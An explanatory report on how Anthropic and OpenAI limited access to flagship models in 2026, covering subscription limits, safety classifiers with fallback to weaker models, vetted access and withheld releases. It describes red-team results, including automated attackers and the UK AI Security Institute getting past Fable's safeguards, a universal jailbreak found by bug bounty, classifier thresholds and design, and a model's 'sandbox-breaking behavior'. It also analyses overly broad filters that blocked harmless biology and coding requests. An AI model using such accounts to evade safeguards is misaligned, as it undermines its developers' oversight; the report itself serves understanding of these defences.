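# How AI developers limit access to their flagship models: subscription tiers, safety classifiers and competition

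## What does it mean to limit access to a flagship model?

A flagship model is the most capable AI model that a developer offers. In November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant, had Claude Fable 5.2 as its flagship, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had GPT-6.2 Astra. Both are large language models, which read text and produce text or code, and both can work through long tasks with little supervision.

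Neither company offers its flagship to everybody on the same terms. People with free Claude accounts cannot use Fable, and paying subscribers can use it only within limits. If a subscriber asks for help with research on a virus, an older and weaker model will probably answer instead, but a laboratory that has passed Anthropic's checks can ask the flagship the same question. Developers also sometimes finish a model and don't release it outside the company.

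Developers mostly give two kinds of reasons for limiting access. The strongest models can find and exploit software flaws or help with dangerous biology. They also need so much computing hardware that demand can exceed supply.

### One model, several products

Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Customers pay to use the model on the developer's computers. The developer chooses the product's name, speed and price, and adds filters that check what goes in and comes out. It can change any of these without training a new model, so one trained model can become several products.

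Fable is the clearest case because it shares an underlying model with Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic offers Fable to all users because it has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos goes to organisations that apply for it. The September versions had the same arrangement, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes them as one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also have an optional fast mode, which costs twice as much and produces text up to 2.5 times faster.

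OpenAI also uses different names for the same model. In September its flagship was GPT-6 Astra, but Engadget's *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you* explained that subscribers had to pick "GPT-6 Pro" to use it in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation. The name Astra appeared only in ChatGPT Work, for longer office tasks, and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also mentions in passing a configuration for lawyers, Astra for Law.

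A model tier is a size and price class within one developer's range, so the models themselves differ between tiers. Anthropic sells Opus below Fable. At OpenAI, the number in a model's name gives the generation and the word after it gives the tier. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced this system in June with three tiers, from the flagship Sol through Terra to the small, cheap Luna. In September OpenAI put Astra above Sol, and by November it was describing Sol as its model for everyday work.

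"Flagship" therefore describes a model's current rank in its developer's lineup, which changes quickly. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026) reports that from July, Sol was available in ChatGPT to anyone on the Plus plan or above. Sol was OpenAI's flagship in August but only its second-best model in September, so Plus subscribers were no longer chatting with the flagship, although OpenAI had taken nothing away. Not everyone needs the flagship, however. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) notes that Anthropic itself recommends Opus 5.5 for ordinary work, although Fable 5.2 outscored it on almost all of the company's tests.

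Customers pay for these models in two main ways. Software companies and other developers use the API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send requests to the model. They pay by the token, a unit of text that is roughly a short word or part of one. Input tokens (what the customer sends) are cheaper than output tokens (what the model writes). Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

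Suppose a law firm's software sends Fable 5.2 a 30,000-token contract and gets back a 2,000-token summary. Reading the contract costs 24 cents and writing the summary costs 8 cents, for a total of 32 cents. At the prices Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same job on GPT-6.2 Sol would cost 8 cents. Hardly anyone would care about the price at this scale. But a model that works alone for hours on a large body of code may read 5 million tokens and write 300,000, which would cost $52 on Fable 5.2 before any discounts.

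Most individuals instead have a plan, a monthly subscription that sets which models they can use and how much. The same plan name can refer to different tiers at different companies. OpenAI's Pro plan costs $100 or $200 a month, more than its $20 Plus plan, whereas Anthropic's Pro plan is below its Max and Ultra plans. Both companies also sell plans to organisations, under names such as Team, Business and Enterprise.

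A plan's usage limit is the amount of use it includes per week or per few hours. In September, OpenAI estimated the limits for GPT-6 Astra at 5 to 45 messages per five hours on Plus and 100 to 900 on the $200 Pro plan, Engadget reported. The ranges are wide because a message that starts a long task uses far more of the allowance than a quick question. Subscribers who run out can often buy usage credits, prepaid money that the developer draws down by the token.

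### Four kinds of limit

The most familiar limits are based on price and plan. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, Max and Ultra subscribers can use up to half of their weekly usage limit on Fable. Fable uses up the allowance faster than Anthropic's other models do, so that half covers less use than it would with another model. Pro subscribers have to buy usage credits for Fable, and free users cannot get it. These rules limit how much customers can use the model, whatever they want it for, and a customer with enough money can get past them.

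Users notice this kind of limit when they reach it, because the model is missing from the menu or their allowance runs out. Those on the lowest tier may get a substitute. Free ChatGPT users never received GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s most powerful AI model is now available*, but OpenAI gave them Luna about a month after Sol's launch.

Developers can limit access by topic with a classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and stops the main model from responding to some of them. Paying more does not remove this limit. Fable 5.2's classifiers, for example, block most biology research and requests to write working attacks on software. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cybersecurity requests and Claude Opus 5 answers the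 biology ones. Handing a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it is called fallback.

Whether users notice a safety classifier depends on their work. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it promised to tell users whenever a fallback occurred, and in its early data, more than 95% of sessions had none. That figure is an average across all users. An immunologist may run into the classifiers all day, while a marketing copywriter paying the same price may never learn they exist.

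A classifier can also act without users realizing it. OpenAI's system for GPT-5.6 can pause an answer partway through while a larger model reviews the conversation, then resume if the review finds nothing wrong. OpenAI warned customers that these reviews would slow some requests, but a user who missed the warning would probably blame a slow connection.

A developer can also use vetted access, offering a less restricted version only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. For example, organisations doing security work or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through one of two verification programmes. Vetting partly makes up for a weakness of classifiers, which have little information beyond the text they process. A request to find the weak points in a hospital's network looks much the same whether it comes from the hospital's own security team or from a criminal.

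People notice vetting when they apply and are rejected, or when they learn that a competitor got access before them. Most users would never have requested the model, so they have no reason to miss it.

The last way to limit access is to delay a model's release or not release it at all. Rojas reports that OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but scrapped the release after the model fell short of the company's safety and alignment standards in internal tests. (Alignment here means, roughly, that a model does what its developer and users intend.) OpenAI did release GPT-6.1 Sol, the everyday model of the same generation, so a developer can hold back one tier and still sell another.

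Delay differs from the other three because outsiders may not notice it. Anyone can see that a model is missing from a menu, but outsiders learn of an unreleased model only if the developer announces the decision or somebody leaks it. Any count of delayed and withheld models is therefore a minimum.

A single decision can belong to two of these kinds. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an early model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a group of companies and other organisations that secure important software, and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the partners. The partners had vetted access, while Anthropic withheld the model from everyone else. Less than three months later, Anthropic released a public version with similar capabilities, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model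 for general use* (2026) reported.

The launch of GPT-6 Astra combined even more limits. OpenAI first slowed the release to add safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Organisations in the Daybreak Access programme then got the model first, and subscribers on the larger paid plans and API customers got it some days later. Users on OpenAI's Free and Go plans did not get it. Only a small group of trusted testers could use the model's strongest cybersecurity capabilities, and no one else could buy access to them.

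A limit on a subscription plan may reflect a shortage of computing capacity rather than a pricing decision, and a safety classifier may also serve a commercial interest. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it told subscribers that the model would leave their plans after two weeks and return when computing capacity allowed. Fable 5's classifiers were built to detect distillation, the training of another model on a stronger model's outputs, among other things. Anthropic presented this as a safety matter, since a copy might come without safeguards, but a company also has commercial reasons not to want its product copied.

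### Earlier history

Staged release is older than any of these products. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version. The company worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations on a large scale. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November 2019, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers thought the caution was sensible, while others thought it was a publicity stunt. The episode made delayed, gradual release a recognised way to publish a model.

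GPT-2 still ended up as a file that anyone could download. With GPT-3, in June 2020, OpenAI instead kept the weights on its own computers and let customers use the model through an API. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) makes the general case for this approach. Nobody can recall published weights, and anyone who has them can remove the safeguards. A developer that keeps the weights can monitor how people use the model, cut off those who abuse it and change the rules later, while everyone else still gets most of the benefit. The drawback is that the developer makes those rules, and outsiders cannot examine the model itself. Anthropic and OpenAI have long run their flagships this way. Everything in the previous section depends on it, because a developer cannot ration or filter the use of a file that is already on other people's machines.

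### Releases from April to November 2026

By 2026 the two companies were releasing new versions every few weeks. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and it was the company's newest flagship for ten weeks.

| Date (2026) | Developer | Release | Who could use it first | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
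| 7 April | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | Project Glasswing partners and over 40 other organisations | Anthropic |
| 9 June | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable: paid plans and API; Mythos: Glasswing partners | Axios |
| 26 June | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (preview) | A small group of trusted partners | OpenAI |
| 9 July | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 (general release) | ChatGPT, Codex and API users; Sol from the Plus plan up | Notebookcheck |
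| 1 September | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Fable: general release; Mythos: vetted partners | Axios |
| 3 September | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Daybreak Access organisations, then paid plans and API | Axios |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Fable: general release; Mythos: vetted organisations | Anthropic |
| 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans, and API | Rojas |

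## Why did Anthropic release one model as two products?

Anthropic split the model because it wanted to sell it widely but could not yet distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones very precisely. Fable therefore filtered whole subjects, and Mythos went to a few customers who needed those subjects.

### From April to June

*Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the public first learned of the model through an accidental data leak in March. By the time Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it had used the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about. DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic found them in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the OpenBSD operating system, was 27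 years old.

Anyone who finds such a flaw can fix it or exploit it, and Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give those fixing flaws a head start. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits, according to Quartz (2026). Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) reports that the programme had roughly 50 partners at first and 150 by June. Anthropic also published a 244-page document on the model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that it had never done that for a model it wasn't selling.

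Everyone else had to wait because Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards on an Opus model first, where a failure would do less harm. In April, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison called the delay "a reasonable trade-off" because the security risks seemed credible to him.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Both models cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so approved customers paid nothing extra for the one with fewer restrictions. These prices were less than half those of Mythos Preview, but twice those of Opus 4.8.

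Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company was releasing the model now because it felt more confident in its guardrails. Some evidence supports that confidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an automated attacker had up to 400 turns to get a model to complete a short hacking task, and could go back and try again when blocked. The attacker succeeded on 73% of tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, got past Fable's safeguards on single hacking questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get Fable to carry out several steps of an attack, but it could not reliably get a complete one.

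### What the model could do

Anthropic compared Mythos 5, with its safeguards off, to Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, which was then the best model it sold to the public. The tests ranged from finding a security flaw to writing an exploit, which is working code that uses the flaw to attack.

| Test | What the model had to do | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw from a short description | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |
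| OSS-Fuzz | Find a new way to crash a fully patched program | 80.0% | 76.7% | 61.5% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Make that program write to memory improperly, or worse | 32.4% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| ExploitBench | Complete the steps towards taking over V8, the engine that runs code in Chrome (average share completed) | 78% | 69% | 40% |
| Firefox 147 | Write a complete working exploit | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |

Opus 4.8 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at reproducing known flaws, but the gap widened as the tasks got closer to a real attack. In the Firefox test, each model got a set of known browser crashes and had to turn one into code that could read and copy a secret file. Opus often got partway but rarely finished, and the gap between the models was tenfold.

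Anthropic got the 88.4% by testing Mythos against Firefox's code engine alone, without the sandbox that normally contains an attack, so the figure doesn't show how often Mythos could break into an ordinary copy of the browser. The UK AI Security Institute's tests were closer to real conditions. Mythos 5 took over a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, but never took over a similar network with basic defences added. Nobody was defending either network. The institute judged that the model could attack small, weakly secured company networks once it was inside.

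Anthropic put Mythos 5 in the lower of its two risk tiers for cyberattacks. Its rules apparently did not require the new safeguards, and it says it chose to add them because of the test results.

The biology evidence is harder to interpret. In the launch post, Anthropic gave most space to a test involving adeno-associated viruses, which are harmless in themselves and carry gene therapies into cells. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplied 1,000 unpublished variants of the virus's outer shell. Each model had to estimate how likely each variant was to assemble properly. It had no examples from the test set to learn from and could submit only once. The baseline was ESM-2, an AI model specialised in proteins.

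Mythos 5 beat it by reasoning alone, but so did every Claude model tested from Sonnet 4.6 onward, including ones that Anthropic already sold without a broad biology filter. Mythos 5 stood out mainly when Anthropic gave the models training data from a different type of the virus. The other models did worse with this misleading data than without it, while Mythos 5 did about as well either way. Anthropic took this as a sign of better scientific judgement, which seems fair, though the finding is narrower than the launch post suggests.

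Anthropic gave more weight to an exercise with people. Six biologists with PhDs, each working with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop fungus. Three teams included plant disease specialists and three were generalist teams. Two of the generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Six teams is a tiny sample, and every team had the model, so some of the generalists may just have been better. Still, if a model can stand in for rare expertise in defending crops, it might also help someone without that expertise attack them.

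Testers also found serious weaknesses. The model rarely had original ideas, and it sometimes carried out a plan even after noticing a flaw in it. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, and so did not reach the company's upper threshold for this risk. But it called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models.

### Why the safeguards were too broad

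Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. By June it was no longer sure this was enough, because a well-equipped group could get help with dangerous research by asking questions that never mention a weapon. A classifier that has to catch those questions will also catch many from ordinary researchers. Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 and promised to narrow the filter later, rather than spend longer training the classifier to tell them apart.

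Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as possible, even with overly broad safeguards, and Penn acknowledged that these would block some harmless requests. This disadvantaged people whose harmless work looked suspicious, while everyone else benefited from the earlier release.

### The other options

Anthropic could have kept withholding the model. Ordinary users and specialists outside Glasswing would have kept Opus 4.8, and the defenders' head start would have lasted longer, at least until another developer caught up. But Anthropic would have given up most of the income from its best model about a week after confidentially filing to go public. Forrester thought a company in that position was never going to withhold such a model indefinitely.

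Anthropic trains Mythos 5 to refuse harmful requests, but it did not rely on that training alone. In tests using single requests, the model without any classifier responded harmlessly to 97% of harmful requests and refused only 0.03% of harmless ones on sensitive subjects, so ordinary users would hardly notice the safeguard. However, a patient attacker breaks a job into innocent-looking pieces. Opus 4.6 has no classifier that blocks hacking, and the automated attacker got the model to complete most of the attacker's tasks, although some were mild enough that a refusal would have been debatable. Trained refusals would also have hindered legitimate security teams, because a developer can switch off a classifier for one customer but has to make and test another version of the model to remove a trained refusal.

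A third option was to sell only Fable, with whole topics filtered for every customer. Ordinary users would have had the same product they have now. Anthropic would not have had to vet customers, but the Glasswing partners would have had no successor to Mythos Preview, and the people best placed to fix dangerous flaws would have been using a weaker model than the one that found them.

Selling two versions solved that problem only for customers Anthropic had already approved. In June hardly any biologists had approval because the biology access programme had not opened, so for most biologists the two-product plan worked just like a filter with no exceptions. TechSpot quotes Penn as saying that, of all the approaches, this one "emerged as the most viable". The filter affected most people so little that it's hard to see which other approach would have been better in June.

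### Was Opus the real alternative?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thinks Fable should be compared with Opus, the model users would have had without it. A user who gets sent back to Opus 5% of the time would otherwise have had Opus all the time. Many of the complaints about Fable compared it with an unfiltered Mythos instead.

This was right for most users in June. Opus 4.8 stayed on sale on the same terms, so anyone who disliked Fable could ignore it. The 5% figure may overstate the loss, because Anthropic counted every session with at least one fallback, even if Fable gave dozens of other answers in that session.

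But the argument shows only that Fable left nobody worse off than before. A virologist whose questions all trigger the classifier still gets Opus and gains nothing. Software developers can do worse, because a blocked API request fails by default and goes to Opus only if the developer has arranged for that. A program running unattended overnight could stop at the first block, whereas Opus alone might have finished the job.

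The comparison also leaves out the option of delaying the release. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that by September the biology safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine than they had at launch. So the alternative to releasing Fable in June was arguably three more months of Opus, followed by a better Fable. But waiting might not have produced the same improvement, because Anthropic improved the classifiers using complaints from Fable's users, which it could not have collected without a launch.

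Mowshowitz's argument is therefore a good defence of releasing Fable in June, but a much weaker defence of keeping the filters broad once it was out, because the alternative by then was narrower filters.

### The 30-day retention rule

Users of Fable and Mythos also had to let Anthropic keep all their prompts and the models' answers for 30 days, even if they were businesses or reached the models through another company's cloud service. Anthropic promised not to train models on this data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

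The reason is that a classifier may miss an attack spread over many requests. Reviewing a month of traffic can reveal the pattern and show where the classifiers are blocking harmless work. Another reason, reported by Willing (2026) in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, is that some attackers had used login details stolen from Anthropic's business customers. Traffic from a stolen account looks like a trusted customer's until somebody examines what the account is doing.

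The new retention rule changed little for individual subscribers, because Anthropic already kept their data for a time. But many businesses had contracts under which Anthropic stored none of their data. The rule overrode those contracts for Fable and Mythos, with no opt-out, as Forrester warned its clients. Banks, healthcare providers and law firms told Anthropic that they could not send confidential records to a model under the rule, and Microsoft restricted its own employees' use. For these customers the rule was a bigger obstacle than the classifiers, since a hospital's billing department, for example, might be unable to use Fable even if it never asked a question that the model would block.

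Anthropic made a concession within three months. In August, the day after OpenAI described a similar system, an Anthropic employee confirmed that the company was working on a way for customers to hold the monitoring data themselves, The Stack reported. Anthropic announced the system, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, alongside Fable 5.1. Software still checks for misuse, but the records stay in the customer's cloud account, and by default the customer's staff review anything suspicious. Anthropic had developed the system with more than 100 customers, so the work must have started well before OpenAI's announcement.

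Anthropic's *Covered Models* still sets 30-day retention as the default for every version of Fable and Mythos up to 5.2, so Willing's headline goes too far in saying that Anthropic dropped the requirement. Eligible businesses can use Fable with no retention until the new system reaches them, but only for their own internal work, and Anthropic can withdraw the option. The exception suggests that Anthropic considers the 30-day record useful but not essential for every customer.

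### Versions 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic suspended both models in June and later restored them. It has kept the two-product arrangement, but Fable now blocks less. Fable 5.1 could search for software flaws, which Fable 5 could not, but requests to write exploits still went to an Opus model. Anthropic said programmers could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of that drop came from allowing a task it had previously blocked, rather than from better detection.

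Blocks fell by about another 55% with version 5.2 in November. Help Net Security reports a drop of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Research biology has stayed off limits throughout. Anthropic again judged that the model fell short of its upper threshold for biological weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but complained that the company had not made clear what result would have crossed that threshold.

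Mythos no longer has much of a lead over Opus at finding flaws. In a test with 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%. Mediasat notes that the two were roughly level on Anthropic's other tests of this skill. In June, though, Mythos had its largest lead in writing exploits, which tests of finding flaws do not measure.

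## How does a classifier decide what the flagship will answer?

A classifier scores how likely each exchange is to be dangerous. Anthropic chooses the score at which a weaker model takes over from Fable. That choice is difficult because nearly everyone who triggers the classifier is harmless.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a pharmacology student asks Fable how research on snake venom led to captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. A classifier first scores the question, then keeps updating the score while Fable writes its answer. The score is an estimate of the probability that the whole exchange belongs to a category Anthropic blocks.

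If the score stays below a set threshold, the student gets Fable's answer and never notices the check. If it crosses the threshold, Fable stops, an Opus model answers instead, and Anthropic tells the student about the switch.

Anthropic built these classifiers by extending ones it already used on other models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fable's classifiers may differ in the details.

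That version has two stages. The first is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation, so it can check every exchange. It averages its score over recent tokens so that a single alarming word won't trigger it. When the average is high enough, a small language model trained for the purpose also checks the exchange. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, but the full system flagged only 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the exchanges it received.

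The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the second classifier's. A score of zero means even odds that the exchange is harmful, and higher scores mean that harm is more likely. In an example with invented scores and thresholds, the venom question scores 2 on the probe and −3 on the second classifier. The final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, or a probability of harm of about 44%. The student gets an answer from Fable if the threshold is 50%, but from Opus if it is 40%. Anthropic can therefore change who answers a question by moving the threshold, without changing either the model or the classifier.

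### Which requests go to Opus

Besides cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, Fable 5's classifiers covered distillation and the development of rival AI models, which raise separate questions about competition.

The cybersecurity classifier covered exploits, searches for flaws, and other steps of a break-in, such as scouting a network and moving from one computer to the next. The biology filter at first blocked almost every question, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

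Anthropic has since narrowed both filters. The table shows which model would normally answer some typical requests, based on Anthropic's announcements and Help Net Security's description of version 5.2.

| Request | Fable 5 in June | Fable 5.2 in November |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting a blood test | Often Opus | Fable |
| Searching source code for security flaws | Opus | Fable |
| Testing a network's defences by trying to break in | Opus | Opus |
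| Writing an exploit | Opus | Opus |
| Research in virology, toxicology or molecular design | Opus | Opus in most cases |

In June, every fallback went to Opus 4.8, but by August the biology fallbacks went to Opus 5 instead. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as capable, but less able than Fable to help someone with bad intentions in biology. Switching models limits misuse only if the fallback model is weak enough, which may be why Anthropic does not use the newer and stronger Opus 5.5 as the fallback.

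It was unclear at launch whether customers would pay Fable's price for an answer that Opus wrote, a question raised in iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, or 10 cents rather than 5 for a 2,000-token answer. The difference hardly matters for a single question, but it could matter to a company whose software sends thousands of requests a day.

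At launch, the promise of a notice also had an exception for the safeguard against developing rival models, which worked without notifying the user. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic soon reversed this, apologised, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

### Where the method came from

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) introduced the method at Anthropic. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for what the classifier should allow and block. For chemical weapons, allowed topics included explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, while blocked topics included acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals.

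A language model then wrote a large number of harmful and harmless questions and answers, and the researchers trained the classifiers on them. The harmless examples are essential because a classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry might learn to block chemistry in general. Anthropic can change what a classifier covers by rewriting the rules, generating new examples and retraining it, without changing the main model.

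The researchers invited 405 people to attack a first version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer most of the dangerous questions in a subject. The testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying, but none got sufficiently detailed answers to all ten test questions. This version refused far too many harmless requests, so the researchers built an improved one. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power than running the model without classifiers.

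These results come from two versions of the system, so they don't show that a single version was both very secure and rarely in the way. The 3,000 hours of human testing applied to the first version. The researchers tested the improved one with automated attacks, and it refused more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. Anthropic later reported that one universal jailbreak had turned up in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses.

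The 23.7% was also a real obstacle. A developer short of hardware would need nearly a quarter more of it to serve the same customers. Cunningham and colleagues brought this cost down sharply by having cheap checks do most of the work. They compared four designs:

| Design | Computing used by the classifiers (older design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per million test queries |
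|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate checks on questions and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier reading question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then second classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The clearest improvement in the paper is the lower added cost. If the older design added about 24% to the cost of running a model, the newest would add less than 1%.

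Most of the reported drop in refusals, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%, did not come from the new design, because the older design refused only 0.073% in the researchers' own comparison. Two of the other designs refused slightly less than the final one. The probe alone also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers it was compared with, which is a reason to check scientists' questions a second time.

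The last column is based on very few cases. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final design and found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. They would have found about four at the older design's rate, though some of the difference could be luck.

### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more harmless requests. To set the threshold, the researchers first decided what share of ordinary conversations they would block, for example 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. Then they measured how many attacks still got through.

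Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are probably harmless. Anthropic chose a much larger margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Because of this margin, a user who gets only slightly past the classifier will probably reach nothing dangerous.

Even an accurate classifier will mostly stop harmless people if dangerous ones are rare. Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 sessions are malicious, and a classifier catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 4% of the harmless ones. It stops 99 malicious sessions and about 40,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 in 400 flagged sessions is malicious.

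Because nearly all flagged sessions are harmless, it makes more sense to hand flagged requests to another model than, say, to close the customer's account. Better detection would do little for ordinary users. Catching all 100 malicious sessions instead of 99 would stop one more attacker, but the same 40,000 harmless sessions would still be interrupted.

Now suppose Anthropic raises the threshold, so that the classifier catches 90% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest. The number of interrupted harmless sessions falls to about 4,000, but 10 malicious sessions get through instead of 1. Keeping the lower threshold may be worth the 36,000 extra interruptions if one of those nine additional malicious sessions could help somebody build a biological weapon, but it probably isn't if the attacker could get the same help from an older model with weaker safeguards.

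Anthropic also uses "false positive" more narrowly than most users would. Its report on Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. Anthropic intends to block many questions from a virologist working on a vaccine, even though she is harmless, because it cannot tell her apart from someone working on a weapon. Even if Anthropic eliminated every false positive by this definition, Fable would still be of little use to her.

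### Why a session average misleads

Anthropic said at launch that the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions. But a session can be one quick question or a day of programming, and long sessions give the classifiers many more chances to make a mistake.

Suppose each harmless request has a 0.1% chance of triggering the classifier. A session of 50 harmless requests then has about a 5% chance of triggering it at least once (1 − 0.999^50), and a session of 500 has about a 39% chance. The classifier is equally accurate in both cases, but it will seem much worse to a programmer who works in long sessions.

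This calculation assumes that requests are independent, but requests in the same session tend to be about the same thing. Somebody who asks one question about a virus will often ask another. Blocks therefore cluster, so fewer sessions have a block than the calculation suggests, but those that do may have several.

The subject matters even more than the length. If 5% of sessions were about biology and the classifier blocked all of them, the average fallback rate would be 5% even though nobody else saw a fallback. A small informal test from June, posted online by seconds0, found a similar pattern. Of 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test, Fable 5 blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics, and Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fifteen questions per subject are too few to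 show that the filter was stricter on high-school biology than on virology, but the gap between biology and philosophy is too large to be chance.

Security researchers had similar complaints. Valentina Palmiotti, who heads a research team at IBM, said Fable rejected even harmless tasks such as reading a blog post, SC Media reported. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, said asking for secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards.

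The difference between requests and sessions also explains part of the gap between Fable's 5% and the 0.05% in the research paper. The paper's figure is a share of requests, and at that rate about 2.5% of 50-request sessions would be affected. The rest of the gap is presumably because the paper's classifiers screened for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Fable's covered most of biology and much of cybersecurity.

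### How Anthropic changed the filters

The first big change meant more interruptions for programmers. After the US government intervened over a reported way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new cybersecurity classifier, which it introduced when Fable returned on 1 July. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase. Anthropic also said the technique had only allowed routine defensive work, so blocking it probably improved security only slightly.

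Anthropic changed its biology classifier on 7 August. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and "dual-use" research, which can be used for good or harm. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

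Most of the difference was in everyday health questions, schoolwork and clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus, and Anthropic said that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. If Anthropic could remove 85% of biology fallbacks while still blocking dual-use research, then most of the biology questions that the original filter sent to Opus were ones Anthropic was later willing to let Fable answer.

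Opus would probably have answered the student's venom question in June, and Fable after August, because the question is educational. A request for help designing a new molecule based on the venom would probably still have gone to Opus. Anthropic uses captopril to show why the line is hard to draw. The scientists who developed it had to isolate parts of a venom that make blood pressure crash.

When Anthropic began to let users search for flaws with Fable 5.1 in September, it also widened the cybersecurity safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. The safeguards still produced fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, though they triggered more often than those on Opus 5. The July classifier had made false positives more common, so programmers who used Fable over the summer may have noticed a bigger improvement than those who had used it only in June.

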